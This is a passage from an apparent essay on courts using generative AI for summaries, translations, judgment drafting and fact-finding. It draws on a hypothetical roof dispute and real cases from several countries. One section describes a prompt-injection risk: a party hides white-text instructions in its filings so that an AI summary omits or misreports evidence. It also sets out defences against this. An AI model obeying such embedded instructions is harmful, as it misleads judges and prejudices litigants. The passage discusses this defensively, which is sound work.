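The judge can solve that last problem by raising the point at the hearing. If judges do this, Quebec's courts could probably allow them to ask AI for possible contradictions. This would help most when the homeowner has no lawyer to question the neighbour for her. It would still go beyond descriptive selection, so the courts would have to make an exception to their rule rather than reinterpret it.

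### What the error rates show

Courts have published very little about how often AI summaries of evidence go wrong. The most useful figures come from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which piloted a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. The civil servants who use it, like judges, must decide whether to believe someone's account. The pilot ran between May and December 2024, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

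Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even after that, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received.

The 9% figure combines errors with omissions, so it doesn't show how often a summary was accurate but incomplete, like the second summary of the neighbour's statement. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critical paper from a digital rights campaign, points out that nobody knows how the faulty summaries were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. If they were concentrated among complicated cases, the tool would be least reliable in the cases where people are most tempted to use a summary. GPT-4o is also several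 generations old, and a judge using a current model would probably see fewer mistakes.

The pilot's safeguards may matter more than its error rate, because specialists screened the summaries first and few courts have the resources to do that for every document. In April 2026, the Home Office was asked in a parliamentary question how it would prevent inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching its caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris, pointed to human involvement and the requirement to read all the evidence, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

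That requirement is hard to reconcile with the reason for having the tool. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that decision-makers spend substantial time analysing transcripts and that the tools should speed this up. EIN reports an average saving of 23 minutes per case. Some of that saving could come from note-taking. But if decision-makers saved the time by reading transcripts faster, they were relying on the summaries to decide where to read closely. A judge who formally complies with a duty to read could rely on summaries in the same way.

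Misleading summaries also reach judges through the parties' arguments. In *Elden v HMRC*, a tax case from January 2026, the taxpayer's representatives cited five cases to support his appeal. The law firm CMS reports that the judge found the cases irrelevant and their AI-generated summaries, which nobody had properly checked, wrong or misleading.

People also distort documents when they summarise them. The English guidance describes AI tools as "capable of summarising large bodies of text", but the UK Human Rights Blog's summary of the guidance, *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025), made the much stronger claim that AI is "no doubt an indispensable tool" for this task. A fair test would therefore compare AI summaries with those clerks write under ordinary time pressure, not with a perfect summary.

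English judges have piloted AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis. According to Rose, the pilots also tested how reliable the output was and how much checking it needed. The lessons shaped the October 2026 Position Statement, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary does not appear to have published any error rates. Litigants therefore know that a judge must verify every output, but not how often those checks find errors. In June 2026, Scottish Legal News reported that the Ministry of Justice would also test AI assistants that summarise documents and do research for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. Ministers hope to save thousands of hours of preparation, but Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association warned that "the devil is always in the details".

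The Supreme Court of Victoria is trying AI on completed cases, according to Cross-Examined, an Australian legal podcast. The court can check an AI summary against the judgment to see whether it includes the evidence the judge relied on. This is a safer way to test summaries because the case has already been decided, so an omission doesn't harm any litigant.

### Evidence that AI has already summarised

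Reading the underlying document protects the judge only if that document accurately records what someone said. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes an AI tool that English social workers use to record and transcribe meetings. The tool tends to fill in gaps, and the original audio is not kept. Months later, a social worker giving evidence may not recognise the note. Without the audio, a judge who reads the whole note cannot check it against what a parent actually said.

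The Transparency Project also discusses *Cornwall County Council v M* (2026), a case about the care of three children from an abusive home. An independent social worker had used Copilot while writing expert assessments for the court. Several of her reports contained comments that Copilot had evidently generated for her, such as "This version is about half the length, avoids advocacy". She apparently had not reread the text before submitting it. The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot for transcription, grammar and spelling, but he thought an expert's duty to explain other people's part in a report could extend to AI.

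In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). If the neighbour had used AI to tidy her statement before signing it, the tool might well have removed the remark about her sister, and the judge would then have read an original that was complete and authentic but misleading. A declaration would at least have prompted the homeowner's lawyer to ask for the earlier draft. English judges, however, have no general duty to declare that they used AI to summarise the same statement.

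### Chronologies

Like a summary, a chronology depends on someone's choice of what to include, even though its dates are usually either right or wrong. Readers also easily mistake sequence for cause. Suppose a chronology of the roof case records only that the installer fitted the dish on 14 November and the homeowner reported a leak on 21 November. The builder's explanation would seem obvious. A third entry showing that the homeowner photographed a damp patch on 10 November, before the dish was fitted, would undermine it.

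Quebec's courts allow AI to prepare a chronology only from facts the judge has already identified, so the tool does little more than sort and format them. In Victoria, AI can build the chronology from the case materials, which saves much more work but also lets the tool select the events. Under either approach, each entry should name its source. "The neighbour states that the installer was on the roof all afternoon" records evidence, while "Installer on roof all afternoon" reads like a finding.

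### Translations

Translators constantly choose between meanings, even when they leave nothing out. Suppose the neighbour had written in French, "Il a dû marcher sur les tuiles." This could mean that the installer had to walk on the tiles, which she presumably saw, or that he must have walked on them, which is only her guess. The English translator has to pick one meaning, and that choice determines whether the builder has an eyewitness.

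Quebec's courts accept AI translation of texts the judge has written, except draft judgments. The judge knows what the original means, but one who doesn't read the other language well can't tell whether the translation is accurate. The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommends extra caution with AI translation, partly because of possible errors. It also says judges in Hong Kong may consider AI for legal translation. Hong Kong's courts work in both Chinese and English, so many of its judges can check the result themselves.

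Quebec's list of acceptable translations does not include a party's evidence. A judge who can't read French can't compare the translation with the neighbour's statement, so a duty to read the original doesn't guard against errors. Courts solved this long ago by making a translator answerable for the translation. In English civil cases, a party who relies on a witness statement in a foreign language must file the original and have it translated, and the translator must certify that the translation is accurate. A translator could presumably start from an AI draft, but would still have to certify the choice between "had to" and "must have". The homeowner could then bring in another translator to dispute it. If the judge privately pastes the French into a chatbot, nobody certifies the answer and neither party can challenge it.

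Singapore's Small Claims Tribunal is piloting generative AI that helps the parties take part in their cases, for example by translating documents. This use is more open because the parties can see the translation and complain about it.

### Hidden instructions in filed documents

To get a summary, a judge usually has to give the tool a document that one of the parties wrote, and that party may have written it to influence the tool. The best-known way to do this is to put white text on a white page, which the judge can't see but the software reads with the rest of the file.

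This can work because a language model receives the judge's request and the document together as text, and can't reliably separate material to summarise from instructions to follow. The builder's submissions might contain a hidden line telling any AI system to report that the homeowner accepts the quality of the work. A judge who checked the summary against the visible text would catch that, because the claim has no source there. A subtler instruction would tell the tool to omit how the neighbour remembers the date. The judge would then receive the second summary, in which every sentence is accurate.

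The English guidance warns judges about white text, which can hide instructions to an AI tool in a document, but does not explain how to find it. It also reminds judges that they are responsible for whatever they issue. Disabling a tool's web access, as the Position Statement requires, doesn't help, because the instruction is already in the document. Quebec's courts advise judges to check the content, origin and format of parties' documents before giving them to an AI tool. Shniger complains that the guidelines never define this check. He is nearly right, as the grid adds only that judges should be reasonably vigilant about a document's origin, format and plausibility.

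One simple check is to paste the document into a plain-text editor, which removes the formatting and makes white words visible. Printing the document and scanning it back in gives the tool only what a person could see on the page. Court staff could do this for every electronic filing, which would be more dependable than expecting each judge to remember.

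## Drafting judgments, from routine text to reasons

Courts disagree sharply about how much of a draft judgment AI may write. Unlike a summary for the judge's own use, a draft judgment can go out in the judge's name as the court's explanation of why a party lost. Quebec's courts want judges to write the reasons themselves, while Brazil's rules let a language model draft a decision for the judge to revise. Courts differ little over the opening pages of a judgment, and more as the text gets closer to the result.

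### Directions, history and undisputed facts

The first order in the roof case would come months before the judgment and set dates for exchanging documents and witness statements, mostly in standard wording. Under the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), routine procedural steps like these are a low-risk use of AI in Brazil's courts, as long as a person supervises them. But such an order can also contain a real decision. If an AI draft left out the usual paragraph allowing expert evidence and the judge didn't notice, the homeowner would have no surveyor to explain the leak and could lose her case as a result.

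Quebec's courts accept AI text for the procedural history and other background if the judge checks all of it, reworks it where necessary and takes full responsibility for it. They also let judges use AI to correct their own writing, but not draft judgments. A Quebec judge may therefore let AI write a paragraph of background but should not ask it to correct the punctuation in her analysis. This exclusion protects the secrecy of deliberation more than it prevents delegation, because a draft analysis reveals what the judge thinks before the parties know, whereas the procedural history is mostly on file already.

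Even when a draft covers only undisputed facts, somebody has to decide which facts are undisputed. Both sides agree that the price was £9,000 and that the homeowner reported the leak on 21 November. The builder also says that the satellite installer walked on the tiles. The homeowner wasn't watching and says nothing about it. An AI draft might list the installer's walk as undisputed because nobody denied it, and the court would then have accepted half of the builder's explanation before the analysis began. The judge can avoid this by listing the agreed facts herself and asking the tool only to turn the list into prose.

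### Lord Justice Birss's paragraph of law

Relying on chatbots to state the law can be risky because they are known to invent cases. In 2023 the English judge Lord Justice Birss told a Law Society conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had used the summary in a judgment. He called ChatGPT "jolly useful". Brown and Spence (2024), in *The UK Courts and Tribunals Judiciary Issues Guidance to Judicial Office Holders*, quote his defence that he took full personal responsibility for the text and that ChatGPT had only done "a task which I was about to do", to which he already knew the answer.

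The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's later advice fits this use fairly well. It suggests treating AI as a source of "non-definitive confirmation" and checking the final text against authoritative legal sources. It also warns that what language models produce about the law is often based heavily on American and historic material. Birss could spot the resulting mistakes because he knew the subject.

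A judge who knows the answer is more likely to notice a false statement in a draft than an omission. In the roof case, ChatGPT might write that a customer who pays to repair defective work may deduct the reasonable cost from the price, which the judge would recognise as correct. But an English court may allow a smaller deduction if the customer never gave the builder a chance to fix the problem, and this homeowner hired another firm. If the draft omits that qualification, the judge may not think of it until the builder appeals. A judge who hears a boundary dispute one day and a leaking roof claim the next will also know fewer subjects well enough than a specialist to trust herself to recognise a good answer.

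A Quebec judge should probably not follow Birss's example, because the courts there advise against leaving legal analysis to AI. She could still use an AI tool to find the wording of a rule in a statute she supplies.

### The analysis and the order

Quebec's courts advise against letting AI draft even part of the reasons in a judgment's analysis. Brazil instead classes drafting on the judge's instructions as low-risk and forming conclusions about how the law applies to the facts as high-risk. A Brazilian judge deciding a dispute over chimney work may therefore tell a chatbot that the work was defective, give her grounds and ask for a draft. If she asks it whether the work was defective, that use is high-risk, and the Conselho Nacional de Justiça forbids judges to use private or outside models for high-risk purposes. The same chatbot will answer both requests, so the classification can depend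 on a few words in the judge's prompt.

The council approved these rules in February 2025. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the member who supervised their drafting, promised that nobody would "be judged by a robot", Itabira Online reported. A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to say so in the decision, so the losing party might never learn of it. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

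Brazil has a practical reason to accept AI drafts, because its courts have tens of millions of pending cases and many of them are nearly identical. A judge who has decided the same point about a bank charge two hundred times doesn't need to write out her reasons to work them out again. The argument is much weaker for the roof case, where she has to decide between two accounts of one chimney.

Quebec's courts include the order in their advice against AI drafting, although it comes last, is usually short and can seem like clerical work. "The homeowner shall pay £6,500" leaves open when she must pay, with what interest, and who bears the legal costs. A draft order will settle these points, and a judge who is thinking about the chimney dispute may approve it without having considered them.

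### What reasons are for

It matters who writes the reasons for a judgment because they explain the result as well as record it. A builder who loses £2,500 is entitled to know why. Suppose the judge disbelieved him because he changed his story under questioning, but an AI tool that has only the documents writes that the photographs contradicted him. That may be a good ground, and the result may be right, but the court has told the builder something untrue about why he lost. He might pay a lawyer to attack the photographs on appeal when the judge actually decided against him because of his own evidence.

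An AI draft can still give a litigant an honest explanation if the judge checks whether each reason was actually hers and deletes any that were not. The explanation might even be clearer, because language models are good at turning legal shorthand into plain sentences. Judges also tidy up their reasoning when they write without help, and no judgment fully records how the judge reached a view. But a judge who writes her own reasons at least has to start with what she remembers thinking.

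An appeal court mostly compares the reasons with the record and the law, which it can do without knowing who wrote them. A draft that gives a page reference for every finding would make that comparison easier. But an AI draft may cover more than the judge considered. When a judge forgets an argument, her reasons usually have a gap, which the losing side can appeal. An AI draft based on the full file will probably answer the argument whether or not she considered it. If she didn't, the appeal court would see no sign of the mistake.

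AI drafting most harms the discipline of writing, which Justice Sheehan valued as a test of first impressions. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), an Argentine appeal ruling, Judge Martín Zacchino quotes the jurist Fernando Díaz Cantón, who thinks the duty to state reasons makes judges more self-critical from the start. But a language model will usually produce reasons even for a wrong conclusion. In a dispute between a builder and a homeowner, it could write a fluent judgment for either side, so a good draft is almost no evidence that the judge is right.

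### A conviction with a chatbot's reply in it

In June 2025 a judge sitting alone in Esquel, a town in the province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbing a flat and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence had objected to the two most important pieces of evidence. It challenged footage from nearby security cameras because it had seen no formal record of how the police collected the footage, and an expert's comparison of that footage with the accused and his car because the comparison's date differed from the one in the notice to the defence. The judge rejected both objections in point IV of his judgment. Just above that point he had left this line, in Spanish: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

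The three appeal judges noticed the line when they read the judgment to deal with the defence's complaints. In October 2025 they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge, though using AI was not in itself the problem. The Poder Judicial de Chubut's *Directivas para el Uso Ético y Responsable de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2025) govern any personal use of generative AI in official work. As the appeal judges quote them, the directives allow AI to help with ideas and drafts, but a professional must review every output and nobody may delegate a judicial decision.

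Zacchino thought the judge might have written point IV and asked a chatbot to tidy it, or might have entered the objections and let the chatbot devise the answer. Nothing in the judgment showed which. Judge Hernán Dal Verme reasoned that a court can't convict someone on reasons whose origin nobody knows. Removing the citations had made matters worse, because the accused could not check the sources of the argument against him. Judge Carina Estefanía thought the line and the text below it made delegation probable. She also held that the principles of transparency and supervision oblige judges to disclose such help, although none of the five general directives she quotes expressly requires it.

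The evidence on delegation is mixed. At the end of the trial, the judge announced that both pieces of evidence were valid and that written reasons would follow. He had therefore reached the result, by whatever means, before he delivered those reasons. The word "re-edited" implies an earlier version, but a chatbot could have written that too. The leftover line mainly shows that he did not read the page properly before signing it.

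One of Zacchino's footnotes contains a more damaging detail. Point IV refers to the video as evidence that the prosecution had "presented and reproduced", but the prosecution never played it at the trial. The judge was there, and would probably have caught this error about the disputed evidence if he had compared point IV with his own memory. He had begun his judgment by promising plain language, so that the accused could understand "the path that led me to take this position", but on the video, at least, the text did not describe reasoning he could have followed.

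The case went on to the province's highest court. Its ruling, the Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, discusses AI and the scope of judicial review under a separate heading and refers to "conjectures or uncertainties" about how the judge produced the decision. Uncertainty is the weak point of the Esquel ruling. The appeal judges could have examined the merits of the objections to the evidence, whoever had written the answers. They declined because theirs would have been the first properly reasoned answer the accused received, and he would have lost his right to have another court review it. This makes sense if point IV contained no real reasons, but it contained some, such as that the defence had not shown how the different date had harmed it.

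Estefanía admitted that nobody would have discovered the use of AI without the leftover line. This kind of evidence exposes only careless judges. In a similar case in May 2026, Spain's General Council of the Judiciary opened disciplinary proceedings against a provincial court judge who had drafted a judgment with ChatGPT and forgotten to delete his own questions, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026).

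### What Judge McNall disclosed

In *VP Evans v HMRC*, by contrast, Christopher McNall told the parties how he had used AI, which the Esquel judges had been unable to find out in their case. He disclosed Copilot's summaries and said he had not used the tool for legal research. In the decision of the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), his first using AI, he described weighing the arguments and framing the terms of the order as "entirely mine".

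McNall took his standard from *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, a 2025 Upper Tribunal decision, which requires that a fair reading of a decision make clear that the judge has brought "their own independent judgment to bear" on the issues. His own decision comfortably meets this standard. The tax authority said it had searched nine boxes and disclosed 417 documents. McNall noticed that the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were not on its list. He set out five possible explanations for some other missing letters and found one, that the authority had kept no copies of its own correspondence, inherently implausible. He then ordered a further search, on narrower terms than the taxpayers wanted, and refused them the authority's internal papers.

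A current language model could produce reasoning that reads the same way, so the parties learn something from McNall's account of which tasks he gave to Copilot that they couldn't learn from a fair reading of the reasoning. They have only his word for it, so the account isn't proof, but it is specific enough that a false statement would be a serious matter for him.

### Judgments copied from one side

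Long before chatbots, courts had to decide how much borrowed text a judgment may contain, because judges sometimes copy from the winning side. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a mother and her son sued over brain damage he had suffered at birth, and the trial judge awarded them about $4 million. The judge had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions.

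The Supreme Court of Canada refused to set the judgment aside for that reason. The law presumes that judges do their work with integrity and impartiality, and copying alone doesn't rebut the presumption. The losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not put his mind to the issues and decide them independently. This judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which suggested that he had considered them. The copied reasons were good enough for the Court to review his findings in the ordinary way and identify errors, and it upheld the claim against only one of the doctors.

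*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) is closer to drafting with AI. A woman who had applied to run a city's recreation programme claimed that the city chose a man because of her sex. After the trial, the judge sent out a short memorandum explaining why she had won, and asked her lawyer to expand it into full findings. The city had a chance to object to the lawyer's draft, and the judge's final version differed from it considerably. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt the winner's draft word for word. But it held that even then the findings are the judge's, and an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. In this case, the Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings represented "the judge's own considered conclusions".

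If those judgments survived, an AI draft can't invalidate a judgment merely because the judge didn't write it. In one respect an AI draft is better than a party's, because a language model has no client and so has no incentive to overstate the winner's case.

Nobody argues against a draft that a judge gets privately from a chatbot, whereas the defendants in *Cojocaru* had read the plaintiffs' submissions and could answer them, and Bessemer City could object to the draft findings. A judge who copies from one side has also seen two rival accounts and chosen between them. If she works from a single AI draft, she may never see how convincing the opposite judgment would have looked. An AI draft is also harder to detect. An appeal court can compare a judgment with a party's submissions and count the copied paragraphs, but it can't compare it with a chatbot's draft unless someone has kept the draft.

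Courts could partly make up for these differences. English judges often send a draft judgment to the lawyers in confidence shortly before delivering it, so they can point out obvious slips. The lawyers may not reargue the case, but they could tell the judge that nobody had played the video. Courts could also keep the judge's instructions to the AI and its first draft, so that an appeal court could count paragraphs again.

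The Canadian test also shows how strict the Esquel judges were. In Canada, the accused would have had to prove that the judge had not put his mind to point IV. The mistake about the video might have been enough, but the leftover line alone probably would not have been. In Esquel, doubt about whether the judge had done so counted against the conviction. This approach has some merit when a man's liberty is at stake and only the judge knows what he typed. It also gives judges a strong incentive to hide their use of AI more carefully, unless courts treat disclosed use much more leniently than concealed use.

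### Ten pages from three reasons

Suppose the judge in the roof case has heard the evidence and dictates her conclusion that the homeowner owes £6,500. A photograph shows damp near the chimney before the installer came. The surveyor found a gap in the metal strip there and thought £2,500 was a fair price for the repair. An approved AI tool with access to the whole file turns this into a ten-page judgment. She reads it, changes a few words and signs it.

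For much of the text, the tool put the judge's own reasoning into words. The draft adds the date of the photograph and quotes the surveyor. It also explains that footsteps on 14 November can't have caused damp that was already there on 10 November, a step the judge left out only because it was obvious.

The ten-page draft also goes beyond the judge's three reasons. The builder had argued that the homeowner should have let him come back and mend the roof himself, which would have cost him much less than £2,500. The judge did not mention this argument, perhaps because she had forgotten it. The draft includes a confident paragraph rejecting it because he ignored two of the homeowner's emails, which left the homeowner free to hire someone else. Here the tool picked out the evidence, chose the legal rule and applied it, and the point could be worth over a thousand pounds to the builder. The judge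 is responsible for the paragraph once she signs, but she has decided the point only if she read the emails and considered whether they adequately answered the builder's argument.

So who wrote the reasoning varies from one paragraph to the next. Before signing, the judge could mark every statement in the draft that comes neither from her dictation nor directly from the file. She would then have to decide each marked point herself or delete it. If she deleted them all, she might have two pages left and one argument still to answer. Two pages would be enough for many small claims, and the builder would get a more accurate explanation of why he lost.

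Quebec's courts would advise against the ten pages even if every idea in them were hers, because the tool formulated the reasons. In Brazil, most of the draft would count as low-risk supporting text, but the paragraph about the emails looks like a conclusive judgment on how the law applies to the facts. In England, the ten pages would probably meet the *Medpro* standard, because the paragraph about the emails would read as if the judge had considered the point. *Anderson* also seems to support her, since her dictation serves the same purpose as the trial judge's memorandum. But the city in that case could object to what the lawyer had added, whereas the builder doesn't know that anything has been added.

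Birss, now Chancellor of the High Court, writes his drafts before AI checks them for inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree that what it finds is inconsistent, but he has clarified the wording of his drafts as a result, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). Judges who use AI to anonymise judgments also write them in the normal way first.

The judge in the roof case could do something similar by writing her two pages and then asking the tool which of the builder's arguments she hasn't answered. It would probably find his argument about coming back to mend the roof, and she would have to look at the emails and write the answer herself. Quebec and New South Wales currently advise judges against this because she would have to give the tool her draft. A secure tool would remove much of the reason for that advice.

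## Asking a chatbot for facts that are not in evidence

Suppose the judge in the roof case notices a gap in the evidence when she is almost ready to decide. The builder wrote that the metal strip around a chimney often works loose within months, however well it was fitted. The homeowner never answered this, and nobody asked the surveyor about it. The judge asks a chatbot, which replies that a properly fitted strip should last for decades. That counts heavily against the builder. He doesn't know about the answer, so he can't explain that it describes lead and that he used a cheaper material the homeowner had chosen.

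Courts decide cases on the record so that each party can contest whatever counts against it. This is fair, and it makes mistakes less likely because the party harmed by a fact has the most reason to look for errors in it. A chatbot's summary of evidence already on file may mislead the judge, but the parties have at least seen that evidence, whereas they can't challenge a fact the judge gets privately from a chatbot.

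The main exception is judicial notice, which lets a court accept a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Either the fact is generally known, or anyone can check it in a source that nobody seriously questions, such as a calendar for the day of the week on 14 November. Judges also use their ordinary experience of life to weigh evidence. But most people don't know how long a metal strip lasts, and builders might well disagree about it.

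### Four kinds of question

The judge might put any of these questions to the same chatbot:

- Have other customers complained about this builder's chimneys? This asks for a fact about the dispute or the people in it.
- How long does the metal strip around a chimney usually last? This asks for a general fact about the world, which matters here because it makes one side's account more likely.
- Does "roof", in the contract, include the strip? This asks for the ordinary meaning of a word.
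- What do the homeowner's four repair receipts add up to? If both sides accept the receipts, this is arithmetic on admitted figures.

The sum is the least troubling, because it adds no information to the record and anyone can redo it. Courts usually treat the meaning of a contract as a legal question or close to one, and judges have long consulted dictionaries without asking the parties first. Looking for complaints about the builder is plainly an investigation. General facts cause the most trouble, because looking one up can feel like background reading even when the answer decides the case.

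### The rules on looking things up

The most detailed rules come from the United States and predate chatbots. Under Rule 2.9(C) of the American Bar Association's (ABA's) Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template for state codes, a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently" and may consider only the evidence presented and facts that qualify for judicial notice. The Nebraska Judicial Branch has adopted this wording and also requires judges to make reasonable efforts to stop their staff from breaking the rule. According to the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018), an official comment extends the ban to "information available in all mediums, including electronic", which easily covers a chatbot.

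ABA Formal Opinion 478, issued in 2017, explains how the rule applies online. Judges may research the law on the internet, but generally not "adjudicative facts". ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* summarises these as facts about the immediate parties, including who did what, where, when, how and why. The opinion treats "legislative facts" differently. These bear on law and policy, such as whether a legal rule would discourage people from repairing their homes.

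The ban can cover even general facts, such as the lifespan of a metal strip, depending on how the judge will use them. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, the test is whether the information is "of factual consequence in determining the case", and even general reading about a subject is improper if its purpose is to decide a material fact. A judge may therefore read about chimneys out of curiosity, but not to work out why the chimney in the case leaked. Colombia's Constitutional Court was more permissive when it accepted that a judge might ask a chatbot what autism is. The American rule would permit that question only if the answer would not settle something in dispute.

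The retired Illinois judge Raymond McKoski stresses that judicial notice is narrow. He explains in *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* that the parties must hear about an adjudicative fact and have an opportunity to respond before a judge takes notice of it. A judge also may not have a law clerk do online research that the judge is forbidden to do. *Judges, Arbitrators, and the Internet* describes the opinion as allowing a judge to take notice, from the court's own files, that someone filed an earlier claim against the builder, but not to assume that its allegations were true.

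The opinion is only advisory, although Liou and Tran (2019), in *Internet (Re)Search by Judges, Jurors, and Lawyers*, found at least three courts that had cited it with approval. Some judges considered its approach too strict. According to Keele, the best-known defender of judges' internet research was the federal appeal judge Richard Posner. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), a prisoner without a lawyer complained about when he was allowed to take his acid reflux medicine, and the only expert evidence came from a doctor he was suing. Posner consulted medical websites, which cast doubt on the doctor's evidence, and the court let the claim continue. Posner's approach has merit because strictly limiting judges to the record favours whoever can afford an expert. But his research kept the dispute open, so the doctor still had a chance to answer it, which a party would not have if a judge used a chatbot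 to end the dispute.

Quebec's effect test already excludes some of these uses. In section 4.2 of their guidelines, Quebec's courts also advise judges not to use generative AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. The condition suggests that debate might make the information acceptable. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges against using AI to find new information they can't verify, but that warning is about reliability. The judge in the roof case could satisfy it by checking the strip's lifespan in a trade manual, but the builder still wouldn't know that the judge had looked it up.

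### Solar panels in Gelderland

In June 2024, a judge of the Gelderland District Court in the Netherlands had to value lost solar power. A homeowner claimed that his neighbours' roof extension had made his panels 77% less profitable. The judge estimated, "partly based on ChatGPT", that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years on average, and settled on 27.5, according to a translation in DutchReview's *A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help reach a verdict*. CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* adds that the judge used ChatGPT for the current price of electricity. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025) points out that ChatGPT also contributed to the finding that damaged insulation could not be reused.

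The court later played down ChatGPT's influence and described its answer as a guideline. That may be right, since the judge could have found the same figures elsewhere. But small changes in these figures can affect the compensation. Panels from 2009 would stop working in 2034 if they last 25 years and in 2039 if they last 30. Counting from the date of the judgment, that means either ten or fifteen more years of lost power. If an award covers the remaining life of the panels, an electricity price that is 20% too high makes the compensation 20% too high.

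The three findings also carry different risks. Average electricity prices are published, and the homeowner presumably had bills. A manufacturer or installer could have given evidence about lifespans. Whether the insulation was reusable depended on its condition, and ChatGPT had no information about that except what the judge typed.

Dutch News' *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024) reported that the ruling had "raised eyebrows", and the AI specialist Henk van Ess called it indefensible to base compensation partly on a "language computer". Lawyers disagreed about the ruling. The commentator P. Ernste accepted that the lifespan of solar panels was not common knowledge, but compared ChatGPT's output to information from newspapers, the land registry or Google Maps. On this view, a judge could use the output if the parties had debated it.

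Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison. Both sides can inspect a land registry entry, but ChatGPT's answer can't be traced to a source they could inspect. The judgment did not state the version of ChatGPT, the question the judge asked it or any other source the judge had checked, so nobody could reproduce the answer. Dutch judges have wide discretion to estimate damages, but van Duin and Rietveld argue that this discretion is meant for real uncertainty, such as what would have happened without the extension, and not for facts someone could have found out. They are right about the judgment as written, but their claim that a chatbot is by definition unsuitable for researching facts goes too far if it rules out using one to find the manufacturer's data sheet, which the judge and the parties could then rely on.

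### Reconciling the car payments

ChatGPT's task in *Absa Bank v Masina*, the South African case about a repossessed Mercedes, was to reconcile the driver's payments, which looks much closer to arithmetic. The driver had made the disputed payments manually after a debit order stopped, and the account was R98,204.30 in arrears. Judge Wentzel-Thompson checked ChatGPT's reconciliation and found that the bank had credited the payments after all, and the driver had to return the car.

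This is a good use of a chatbot in one respect, because both sets of figures were already before the court and ChatGPT did not have to supply any facts. The result was central to his defence, but the judge could check it line by line.

But reconciling accounts involves more than addition. Suppose the driver's records show two payments of R5,000 in one week and the ledger shows one credit of R5,000 a few days later. Someone has to decide whether the bank lost a payment or the driver recorded one twice. If an AI tool matches both payments to the same credit without flagging it, the table will look tidy, but the dispute will have been settled in the bank's favour. Such assumptions are more dangerous than wrong totals, which are easy to find with a calculator. Mawson quotes Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, who sees value in using AI to reconcile evidence if the judge checks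 the original records, including what the AI left out and any assumptions it made.

The judge could have made the result safer by sending the table to both sides before the judgment. The driver knew best which payments he had made and could have marked any line he disputed. Disclosure in the judgment helps him only on appeal, after he has lost.

### Judge Newsom's trampoline

American judges have experimented most openly with asking chatbots what words mean. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, was sued over a ground-level trampoline he had installed in a client's garden. His insurance covered claims arising from his "landscaping", but the insurer refused to defend him. The case, *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), reached the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeal court.

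While the court was considering the appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means, then asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Bard, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. Both answered yes, which favoured Snell. He still lost, because in his application for the policy, which Alabama law treated as part of the contract, he had denied that his work included building recreational equipment. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, that was enough to decide the case without settling what "landscaping" meant. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2024) reported that the human judges "believe otherwise" about the trampoline, but the court did not have to decide that question. The chatbots' answers therefore did not affect the result, and Newsom discussed them only in a separate concurring opinion.

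Newsom's argument has merit. Courts often ask what a word means to ordinary people, and language models learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing. A dictionary can define "landscaping" but can't easily show whether people would use the word for a trampoline. He also recognised that models hallucinate and that lawyers might keep asking until they got a helpful answer, so he wanted users to try several wordings of a question and disclose them.

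LawProse, a legal-writing company, predicted that the opinion would go down in history but conceded that almost all of its discussion of AI was not binding. The insurer's lawyer, Allen Graham, said only that it was the first time he had seen a judge use such a program to examine common usage. Newsom grew more confident. In a second case later that year, he asked three models the same question about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each and found that the answers varied slightly but had a common core. Policyholder Pulse quotes him as saying that it would be "myopic to ignore them".

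Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means is like looking it up in a dictionary, but asking whether the trampoline in Snell's case counts as landscaping is close to asking who should win. If Snell had filled in his application differently, the second answer could have decided whether the insurer had to pay for his defence. Adopting that answer would clearly fail Quebec's effect test. A chatbot is also a less stable reference than a dictionary because companies keep replacing the models, so a court that relies on one should at least keep the full exchange, including questions whose answers did not help.

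### The dog in the hot car

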